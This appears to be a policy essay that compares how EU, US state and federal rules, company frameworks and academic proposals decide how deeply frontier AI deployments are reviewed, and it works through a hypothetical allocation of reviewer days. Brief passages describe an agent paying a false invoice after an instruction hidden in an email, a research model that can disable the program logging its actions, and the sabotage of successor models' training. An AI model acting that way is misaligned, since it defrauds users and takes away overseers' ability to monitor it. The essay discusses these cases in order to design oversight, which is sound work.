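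Good documents make the first kind of evaluation less likely. If developer A answers every question in full and developer B leaves gaps, only B has given the AI Office this legal ground for testing its model. The second ground doesn't depend on the documents, so the AI Office could use it to examine the models with the greatest consequence, however well documented they are. The Act therefore allows a minimum depth of scrutiny for these models but doesn't require one.

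If the AI Office evaluates a model, it can examine it in great depth. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure, which has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on, and for every level of access that the developer's employees have. Evaluators may inspect and change the system's internal state while they use it. The developer must not impose technical limits that would materially hinder the evaluation.

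The Commission can also require the developer to stop logging what the evaluators do. This is sensible because a developer that could see the tests could prepare its next model for them.

The rules for outside experts are good too. The Commission chooses them after considering whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, or have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but can't pick one. In Gujarat, auditors became much more honest under a package of reforms that included no longer letting factories choose their auditors.

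In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. This power governs whether a model may be deployed, and the AI Office could use it after a brief or a lengthy review.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how to meet the Act's duties. Under the version published in July 2025, a developer writes a framework for managing systemic risks and sends the AI Office a report on each model. The developer also has independent outsiders evaluate the model, with two exceptions.

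One exception applies if the developer looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The other applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. The second exception saves a lot of repeated work on minor updates, but it also lets the developer's own analysis determine whether outsiders test the model. Suppose a new model matches an old one on every test of weapons knowledge but is much better at working unsupervised. The developer could write an honest comparison that focuses on weapons knowledge, and the outside evaluators who might have noticed the importance of the other change would never see the model.

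An overseer could keep most of the savings by repeating a sample of these comparisons itself, starting with the models that have the most users.

### California

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since copied its thresholds. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws. Each covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Each puts its heavier duties on "large" developers, whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

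The laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The laws therefore define the risk by its consequences, but their coverage depends on computation and revenue.

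A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it identifies dangerous capabilities and reduces the risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

California does not require an audit or registration, and its law schedules no examination that good documents could make lighter. The state relies instead on what developers report and what their employees are willing to disclose.

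The computing threshold also leaves gaps. For example, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fall below it. The company is still covered if any of its models exceeds the threshold, but it must publish risk summaries only for the models that do. So it could release a model that advances the frontier without having to publish a summary. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a less open company could legally publish nothing about such a model.

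### New York and its financial regulator

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes its frameworks and public reports as identical to California's. Other filings go to a different recipient than in California, a new AI office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

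On paper, this brings AI closer to financial supervision than any other American law does. Under the final text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), large developers must register with the office, renew every two years, and pay its costs. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Every three months, they must also send the office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, information that outsiders otherwise rarely get.

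But the act doesn't give the new AI office power to inspect a developer, interview its staff or test its models. The office can write rules, including ones that require more reporting or publication, so it could probably demand longer summaries. Under that wording, it would be much harder to justify sending examiners to a developer's premises. Officials who doubt a summary can ask for another document, but they can't check it against the developer's models the way a bank examiner can check a bank's account of its loans against the loans themselves.

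The legislature wrote that it wanted developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but the duties are less proportional. They are the same for a developer with $600 million in revenue as for one with $60 billion. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue that trains an equally capable model has to publish the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

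One provision could also allow a version of the regulatory dividend. A developer may ask to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months, and the office may agree to any "reasonable schedule", a term the act doesn't define. If the office agreed to yearly summaries from developers whose earlier ones were clear and reassuring, it would repeat what the FSA did with Northern Rock. It could avoid this by publishing a rule that every developer with a powerful unreleased model must send at least four summaries a year.

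The penalties mostly protect the accuracy of the documents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, for example when a large developer makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty is 0.005% of a year's revenue, compared with 3% under the EU's rules. The ban on false statements excludes those made reasonably and in good faith. That is fair to developers, but it means a developer can overestimate its safeguards without breaking the ban, so the penalty can't replace checking the safeguards.

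New York is still hiring staff for its new AI oversight office. On 21 September, Governor Kathy Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened registration on 10 November. A week later, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

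The state also plans to test models. In November the governor announced a centre that her office says will conduct "independent" testing of frontier systems and train safety experts (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). Its researchers will examine whether systems are secure and whether people can manipulate them into producing dangerous results (CBS News, 2026, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*). The centre could supply the expertise that the AI office lacks. But the RAISE Act doesn't require developers to give anyone access to their models, so without their agreement the centre could test only the versions available to any customer. It couldn't test a model with its filters removed, which is the test that best measures consequence.

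Using a financial regulator may also help states compare developers' reports. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that an existing platform for financial regulators could carry confidential AI safety reports between states. Officials in three states could then notice if a developer had described the same incident differently to each of them.

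### Illinois and audits of a company's own promises

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. California and New York have no such requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as part of a broader move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work.

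The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including by following the developer's own framework, and to assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to test the model or decide whether the framework is good enough. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits confirm that companies comply with "their own standards".

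Suppose one developer promises that outside testers will spend 200 hours attacking each model before release, but they spend only 150. Another promises "appropriate testing" and does 10 hours. The auditor would have to report a possible deviation by the first developer and might find nothing wrong at the second. The first developer gets the harder audit because its document is more demanding, so its lawyers will probably advise it to promise less next year.

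The Illinois law uses consequence, measured by computation and revenue, to decide which developers it covers, but auditors then take most of their questions from the developer's own framework document. The law could fix this by requiring every auditor to repeat a short list of tests written by the state, regardless of what the developer promises in its framework.

The auditor is only partly independent. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year, as the factories in Gujarat could under the old system. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor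 to read them on the developer's premises. The state receives a redacted report.

Latham & Watkins also expect a shortage of auditors at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits.

### Federal review in the United States

The federal government's review process is voluntary for developers. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating classified benchmarks, run by the National Security Agency, and a period for the government to review models before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment.

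According to PBS, participation is voluntary and the government gets only 30 days to review a system. This sets a maximum for scrutiny rather than a minimum. Thirty days may be enough for a small update, and a limit stops the government from holding up a product indefinitely. But reviewers who found something alarming on day 28 would have only two days to work out whether it mattered. Secret benchmarks are still useful, because a developer can't tune a model to a test it hasn't seen.

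The administration also opposes much state AI regulation. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with the administration's policy of minimal regulation, so some of the duties described above may be changed or struck down.

### Company frameworks

The state laws let the companies make the most important decision, which is which models get a closer look. Each large developer must make that decision through a framework that defines its own thresholds for recognising a dangerous capability. The companies had such frameworks before any law required them and revise them often, so the details here describe the versions named and may be out of date.

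The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement that could lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff first run automated tests that are easy to repeat on many models. A high score can lead to what OpenAI calls a deep dive, such as attacks on the model by human experts or a laboratory study. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI may also bring in outside testers if it thinks a deployment warrants them.

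Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without preventive measures. If a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. For some capabilities related to AI research, a large internal deployment also requires a review. The company's own governance bodies decide whether the safety case is good enough.

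Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, required a full assessment of any new model that was notably more capable than the last model fully assessed. A model could qualify through a fourfold increase in effective computation, which adjusts the amount of computation for better training methods, or through six months' worth of further training and other improvements. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. A rewrite in February 2026 put more weight on regular risk reports and provided for outside review of them in some circumstances.

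All three companies begin with what the model could do, which is close to the consequence of deploying it. Google DeepMind even assumes in its definition that no safeguards are in place. Reviewing the most capable models more deeply is much better than rewarding the best-written safety case.

The weakness is that the company itself runs the tests that determine whether a model gets closer scrutiny. If a cheap automated test misses a capability, nobody orders the expensive one. The thresholds also depend mostly on what a model can do and much less on where people use it. A moderately capable model that runs the payment systems of 50 banks could have enormous consequences without coming near a threshold for weapons or AI research. In each case, the person who makes the final decision works for the company that wants to release the model.

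Outside reviewers could help with all of these problems, but only if the company isn't the one deciding when to involve them. A simple rule would require an outside evaluation for every model that has more than a certain number of users or access to certain critical systems, even if the model passes every internal test.

### Wills's case for supervision

Wills proposes a law that would let developers train the most powerful models, those using more than a set amount of computation, only if they accepted supervision by officials. Supervisors would first receive regular reports on the developer's activities, safety measures and test results, and could then ask for more information about anything that worried them. At first they might mainly spread good safety practices from one company to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release or require changes.

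Supervision would fill the largest gap in the state laws, since officials could inspect developers themselves. But the amount of computation determines only which developers are supervised, and supervisors decide how deeply to look, starting with the developer's reports. Since Wills expects open companies to get lighter oversight, a developer with reassuring reports might be examined less closely.

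The main objection is that officials with this much discretion may use it badly. They could become too deferential to companies that pay far higher salaries, or delay useful products for arbitrary reasons. Wills accepts both dangers but replies that they depend on how a government designs the system and whom it hires. The full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, adds that governments should use supervision only where the aim is important enough to justify the risks of discretion and no other kind of regulation can achieve it. It argues that frontier AI meets both conditions.

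That answers people who think supervision is too heavy-handed for ordinary businesses. It is less convincing about deference, because the FSA had plenty of discretion over RBS and used it to scrutinise the bank less. A minimum depth of scrutiny for each tier would help, and Wills's proposal doesn't rule one out.

### The Carnegie proposal to regulate companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes that the law cover companies rather than individual models. As an illustration, it suggests covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

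They argue partly that lawyers would struggle to define a model's training computation. Should it include the computation used to generate artificial training data? If a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, does the repeated part count twice? If a covered model invents a better training method and the developer uses it to train a smaller model, is the smaller one covered too? States might reasonably answer these questions differently. A company's research budget is easier to track, and legislators would have to update the figure less often.

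They also argue that some of the worst risks don't come from any one model. A company might fail to guard a secret training method that a foreign government then steals, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. They compare AI developers with banks, where a lapse in procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. By contrast, a drug maker's actions rarely make a drug riskier after it has left the factory. This is a good argument for looking at the whole company, as bank supervisors do.

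Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that laws triggered only when a model shows dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties or disclose them. The same incentive exists in companies' own frameworks, where a high score on a capability test means more work and perhaps a delay. The state laws reduce it slightly, because large developers must describe how they assess capabilities and do what they describe, but the developer still chooses how hard to look. An overseer could reduce the incentive further by making the examination depend on something the developer can't avoid knowing, such as its number of users, and adding to the examination when a model scores high.

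The main problem with a spending threshold is that a small company could release something very dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that only five to ten American companies make them. They see the exemption for smaller companies as an advantage, because it spares start-ups and lets the few available officials work where they are most needed. They also don't want entity-based regulation to be the only kind, and suggest that a law could combine several triggers.

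The reply works well for the first company to reach a dangerous capability, but less well for those that follow a few months later, perhaps more cheaply and with weights that anyone can download. The $1 billion figure may also need updating sooner than they expected. Anthropic was recently spending that much on computing and infrastructure about every nine days. Not all of it went to research, but a threshold that a leading company could pass in a few weeks does little to distinguish the largest developers from other large ones.

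The trigger determines which companies are covered, but not what they must do, because it is designed to work with both light and strict requirements. A legislature could adopt it and then require only a well-written report from every covered company.

### Graded and licensed audits

Other proposals address the depth of scrutiny directly. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and many co-authors proposed four "AI assurance levels" for outside audits of frontier developers. The lowest is a time-limited audit. The highest involves continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

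These levels would make it much easier to say what an audit has achieved. A company can now announce that outsiders have reviewed its model whether they spent three days reading documents or three months testing it. The levels would show the difference, as long as they described the auditor's work and access rather than how well the company's documents are written.

A grade doesn't determine who needs which level, though. If developers choose their own level, careful ones may buy deep audits and careless ones shallow audits, which is the reverse of what an overseer wants. The natural solution is to assign levels by consequence, so that a personal agent with access to a million bank accounts needs a higher level than a recipe app.

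The practical objection is that too few people can do even the basic audits. Dividing audits into levels would partly address this, because auditors could start with the lower levels and save the most demanding work for a few deployments. But nobody has shown that an audit can reliably detect deliberate deception by a leading developer, so the highest level is more of a research goal than something a regulator could require next year.

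Congress is considering a different way to improve audits. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee "independent verification organizations", which large developers would hire to audit them, according to DLA Piper (2026). Virginia has ordered a study of the same idea. An auditor that approved whatever its clients sent could lose its licence. But developers would still hire their own auditors, and auditors might compete for business by being lenient. To discourage this, the government could repeat some of the auditors' tests and withdraw licences from those whose results it can't reproduce. It could also assign auditors itself, as the European Commission does with its experts.

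### How the regimes compare

Almost all of these regimes use some sign of consequence to decide who is covered, but far fewer use it to decide how deep the scrutiny goes. In the table, "documents" includes the developer's own test results.

| Regime | Who is covered | What sets the depth | Can good documents reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | The AI Office's judgement, usually starting with dialogue | Yes, though it can investigate systemic risks regardless |
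| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Yes, by showing that a model is similar to one already assessed |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | No routine examination | There is nothing to reduce |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Review of reports, with no power in the act to inspect | Possibly, through less frequent summaries |
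| Illinois's audit law | Same thresholds, with audits for large developers only | Mostly the developer's own framework | Yes, because vaguer promises leave less to check |
| Federal order of June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | A review of up to 30 days | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Their own most capable models | Capability thresholds that the company sets and tests | Yes, if the company's tests miss a capability |
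| Wills | Developers above a computing threshold | Supervisors' discretion | Yes, if openness on paper earns lighter oversight |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Companies spending over, say, $1 billion a year on research | Left open | Left open |
| Assurance levels | Frontier developers | The level of audit | Not within a level, but a developer might choose a low one |
| Licensed auditors | Large frontier developers | The audit standards, which the government would oversee | Depends on how much auditors must test for themselves |

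## Three deployments scored under three rules

Few of these regimes set a minimum depth of oversight by consequence, so this section uses a hypothetical example with illustrative numbers to show how such a minimum would divide an overseer's time. Suppose an overseer has three deployments to examine and 330 reviewer days for the year, the work of about one and a half people.

A personal agent reads email and makes payments for 4 million people. It can reach about $250 of each user's money, so an attack that worked on everyone could take $1 billion. Its developer has written an excellent safety case.

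A research model works only inside the company that built it, where it writes training code and runs experiments. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that such models often have access to the developer's model weights, security controls and safety tests. A model that sabotaged the training of its successors could do damage that builds up over time and is hard to detect. The developer's safety case is moderate, because it covers theft well but contains little about sabotage. The overseer puts the possible harm at $10 billion.

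A firm with 12 employees plans to publish the weights of a biology model that predicts how mutations change a protein. Its safety case is four pages long. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an assessment of 57 leading tools that rated 13 Red, for high concern, and 15 Amber, which calls for a case-by-case check.

Suppose only a specialist could misuse the firm's model today, which would put the possible harm at $1 billion. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) cites evaluations in which general-purpose AI agents could already choose and operate several biological tools, so misuse may soon take less expertise. Because the firm will publish the weights, the overseer accounts for misuse over the next few years and raises the estimate to $10 billion.

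| | Personal agent | Research model | Biology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Excellent | Moderate | Thin |
| Harm if safeguards failed | $1 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Chance of failure, judged from the documents | 2% | 3% | 10% |
| Expected harm | $20 million | $300 million | $1,000 million |

### Dividing 330 days

Under a documentation rule, the overseer might give one share of its time to an excellent safety case, two to a moderate one and three to a thin one. That makes six shares of 55 days each, so the agent gets 55 days, the research model 110 and the biology model 165.

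A product rule divides the time in proportion to expected harm. The expected harm from the three deployments totals $1,320 million, so the rule assigns a quarter of a day to each $1 million. The agent gets 5 days, the research model 75 and the biology model 250.

Under a floor rule, the overseer spends at least 90 days on a deployment that could do $10 billion of harm and at least 45 on one that could do $1 billion. The floors for the three deployments total 225 days. The overseer reserves another 30 days for a deep review of a randomly chosen lower-tier deployment, and the last 75 for verified concerns, which are problems it has confirmed itself. Each verified concern about a deployment adds a third of that deployment's floor to the time spent on it.

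Suppose the overseer confirms one concern about each deployment during the minimum review:

- The agent pays a false invoice because of an instruction hidden in a test email, which adds 15 days.
- The research model turns out to be able to switch off the program that records its actions, which adds 30.
- Testers train a copy of the biology model on public data and restore an ability that the firm had filtered out, which adds 30.

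The biology firm then asks an AI model to turn its four pages into 200. The firm runs no new tests and changes nothing in the biology model. Reviewers who rely on the documents now grade the safety case as excellent and lower their estimate of the chance of failure from 10% to 2%.

| Rule | Personal agent | Research model | Biology model | Random review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 55 | 110 | 165 | – |
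| Documentation, after the rewrite | 82.5 | 165 | 82.5 | – |
| Product | 5 | 75 | 250 | – |
| Product, after the rewrite | 13 | 190 | 127 | – |
| Floor with additions | 60 | 120 | 120 | 30 |
| Floor with additions, after the rewrite | 60 | 120 | 120 | 30 |

The rewrite halves the biology model's review under the documentation rule and nearly halves it under the product rule, whose probability came from the same document. A square root like the one in APRA's attention formula would soften the second fall, from 195 days to 130, but wouldn't prevent it. The review stays the same under the floor rule because the restored ability is still there. The clearer document may save reviewers some reading time, which they can spend on tests.

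If the original probabilities were right, though, the floor rule is wasteful. It assigns 18% of the budget to the agent, which accounts for only 1.5% of the expected harm. An overseer would accept this only if it distrusted the 2% estimate, and the calculation with Bayes' rule showed how easily such an estimate can mislead. The hidden instruction in this example suggests that 2% was too low, but an invented test can always be made to find a problem. A real overseer might spend 45 days on the agent and learn that its developer had been right.

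### Who scores consequence

The overseer should have a few people who score every deployment and examine none of them, so that no examiner can reduce their own workload by giving a low consequence score to a deployment from a developer they like. Developers supply facts, such as the number of users and the systems the model can change, but the scorers decide what those facts imply.

A panel can check the difficult cases. Under PRISM, the Central Bank of Ireland used panels that included senior staff and risk advisers from outside the supervisory chain of command. The panels usually met right after a major inspection and reviewed judgements about a firm's probability of failure and the actions it had to take. An AI panel should also review consequence, because it has more effect on the depth of oversight.

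The scorers may never have heard of a firm with 12 employees. RAND plans a calculator that would let developers of biological tools enter a model's characteristics and get a risk estimate, though not a safety certificate. An overseer could ask small firms to submit this estimate before they release a model, then use the estimates to decide which models to score first.

The floor should also specify how the days are spent. Toronto Centre's *Turning Risk Assessments Into Supervisory Actions* (2019) gives the example of a medium-sized life insurer supervised by one full-time analyst, with some time from a manager and specialists. The supervisors spend only five days on site gathering information. An AI overseer could likewise use up 90 days reading reports, so at least half the floor should go to tests the overseer runs itself.

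Reviewers also have to finish the biology model's 120 person-days of review before its release. Six reviewers working together would need 20 working days, which would delay the firm by about four weeks.

### When to score again

In guidelines that apply from January 2027, the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026) tells EU bank supervisors to sort banks into four categories, mainly by size, complexity and importance to the financial system. The text reproduced by Better Regulation sets a minimum level of engagement for each category, and supervisors add to it based on what earlier assessments found. They review a bank's category periodically and after events such as a merger.

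For AI, these events should prompt a new score:

- The deployment passes a set number of users, or a hospital or power company starts to rely on it.
- It gains a permission, such as making payments, or loses a limit that someone outside the company enforced.
- The developer plans to publish the weights, or gives staff a version without the usual filters.
- A test shows a large gain in a dangerous capability.
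- A serious incident reveals a kind of harm that the scorers had not considered.
- Another technology makes the deployment more dangerous, as general-purpose agents may do for biological tools.

Scorers should rescore a deployment when the company turns on a tool or loosens a filter, even if the model stays the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the proposal for four assurance levels, warns that such changes can alter a system's risks. Waiting until a new model is announced may also be too late. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

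Delaney and colleagues propose that a developer send the regulator an update within 14 days if a change undermines its safety case for internal use. They also propose a report every three months regardless, because small changes add up. If each monthly update raised the possible harm by 15%, no single update would look important, but the possible harm would grow more than fivefold in a year. Two weeks is a long time for a model that can change its developer's code, so the developer should score a planned change before making it and use the 14 days only for reporting.

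Rescoring is much less useful for the biology model once its weights are public. The overseer could still warn companies that make DNA to order, which can screen orders for dangerous sequences.

### Raising a tier and removing an addition

As under PRISM, staff should be able to raise a deployment's tier on their own judgement but not lower it. Wrongly raising the agent to the top tier would waste 45 days, while wrongly lowering the research model would save 45 days but halve the minimum review of something that could do $10 billion of harm. Developers will also lobby for lower tiers much more often than higher ones, usually by arguing that they are well run, which is a claim about the probability of harm.

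The scorers should, however, recalculate the tier if a fact was wrong, for example if the agent has 400,000 users rather than 4 million. The EBA gives supervisors more discretion by letting them put a large bank in a lower category for the sake of proportionality, unless it is one of the globally important banks. They must base the decision on factors such as size and complexity, not good management, but a bank can still argue about how complex it is.

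Overrides that only raise a deployment's tier would gradually fill the top tier. If staff moved ten deployments up from the middle tier every year and never moved any back, the workload would grow by 450 days each year. Each override should expire after a year unless someone gives fresh reasons to renew it. When it expires, the deployment returns to its calculated tier but never goes below it.

A developer can lower the calculated tier by making the deployment less dangerous. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biology tasks relevant to weapons, suggests giving accredited researchers access to some capabilities that would be too risky to release widely. If the biology firm kept its weights private and vetted its users, the scorers might lower their estimate of the possible harm to $1 billion. The floor would then fall to 45 days and the addition to 15, for a total of 60 days instead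 of 120.

Additions can come down for a different reason: someone independent has checked that the problem is gone. For the agent, the overseer should repeat the attack on the version customers use, with new emails the developer hasn't seen, since the developer might have blocked only the original one. For the research model, the overseer could try to switch off the recording program, then collect three months of logs directly from the company's systems. A tester the overseer chose and paid could do either job. A new explanation or a retest by the developer would not be enough.

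If verified concerns use up all 75 days, the overseer should deal with the deployments of greatest consequence first and, where the law allows, restrict the others until it has time for them. It should not take days from the floors or from the random review, even though the random review would be the easiest to cancel in a busy year.

### Random reviews as a test of the scores

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) similarly checks the data it uses to choose workplaces for inspection. It mostly targets those with high or rising injury rates, which employers report themselves. To verify the data, OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025) also adds a random sample of workplaces with low reported rates to the inspection list. It adds another random sample of employers that failed to report, so that nobody can avoid inspection by not reporting. Software selects the workplaces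 for each round, and a local office that starts a round has to finish it.

An AI overseer could choose deployments for random review in the same way. The reviewers should score the deployment's consequence without seeing the existing score, and then compare the two.

If 20% of the scores in the lowest tier are too low, ten random reviews would have an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If all ten scores turned out to be right, the overseer could be 95% confident that no more than about 26% of the tier's scores were wrong. That limit is loose, and the overseer in the example, with one random review a year, would need a decade to reach it. An overseer ten times as large could reach it in a year.

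### The regulator and the company

A regulator and a company's internal review team could both use this rule, but with different information. The regulator can compare developers and notice that thousands of small products depend on one model. It should publish the tiers and the minimum for each, so that no developer can negotiate its own. It also needs the same facts from every developer, but it can't yet count on getting them for internal models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that there is no standard procedure for reporting on these models.

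The company's team knows about models and permissions that the regulator may not hear of for months. It can score a change on the day someone proposes it and delay the launch until the minimum review is complete. It also has to divide that review differently. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that if a system can call on other AI systems, change their code and start training runs, no single checkpoint captures the combined risk. The team might therefore spend 30 of the research model's 90 days of review before staff get access, 30 while they use it, and 30 checking its work before it goes into the next model.

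Inside a company, the people who want to launch a product should not score its consequence. The research model's score should not come from the head of research, whose staff rely on the model, or from the people who wrote its safety case. UK banks usefully divide this work for the mathematical models they use in lending and trading. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks*, a model's owner is accountable for ensuring that it is in the right tier. Validators independently reassess the tier, and internal audit checks whether the whole system works.

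An AI company could go a little further and have the owner supply only the facts, while a risk team outside product and research sets the score. Internal auditors would rescore a sample and report to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses an arrangement that might suit this work, in which an employee leads the audits and brings in outside specialists. The paper also puts the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so auditors who updated their plan only once a year could miss three releases.

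The biology firm is too small to do any of this. Everyone there probably wants the release to go ahead, so it would need an outside scorer.

The regulator should keep its own floor, however good a company's review team is. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes internal audit as too close to the company to provide credible assurance by itself. The regulator can still learn from the company's scores. If the company placed its research model two tiers lower than the regulator did, one of them has probably missed something.

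### Doubtful answers and their cost

The floor rule does worst when a deployment with a low score has a serious hidden flaw. Suppose a tool that checks prescriptions for 3,000 patients misses a fatal combination of two common drugs. Its score may be accurate, since it could harm at most 3,000 people, but the tool would get no routine review. A documentation rule might have caught the flaw if the tool's safety case was poor.

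Random reviews are an expensive way to find such flaws. Suppose the lowest tier has 200 deployments, four of them with a serious flaw, and a deep review finds a flaw 80% of the time. Ten reviews a year would find:

10 × 4/200 × 0.8 = 0.16 flaws a year

Ten reviews a year would therefore find about one flaw every six years. *Frontier AI Auditing* very roughly estimates that an audit at its lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000. At that price, the reviews would cost $3 million to $6 million a year, or about $19 million to $38 million for each flaw found. The reviews are easier to justify as a test of the scores. To find flaws, the overseer would do better to follow up pharmacists' complaints and run a cheap automated test on every medical product.

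The rule may also be too hard on the biology firm. If each reviewer day takes half a day of staff time, 120 days of review would take 60 working days. That is only about 2% of a year's work for 12 people, but if just two of them understand the model well enough to answer questions, it is 14% of those two people's year. The developer of the personal agent would hardly notice the same burden.

The overseer should therefore spend the first few days checking whether people can already download an equally capable model. If so, the overseer can correct the score and spend most of the remaining days on something else.
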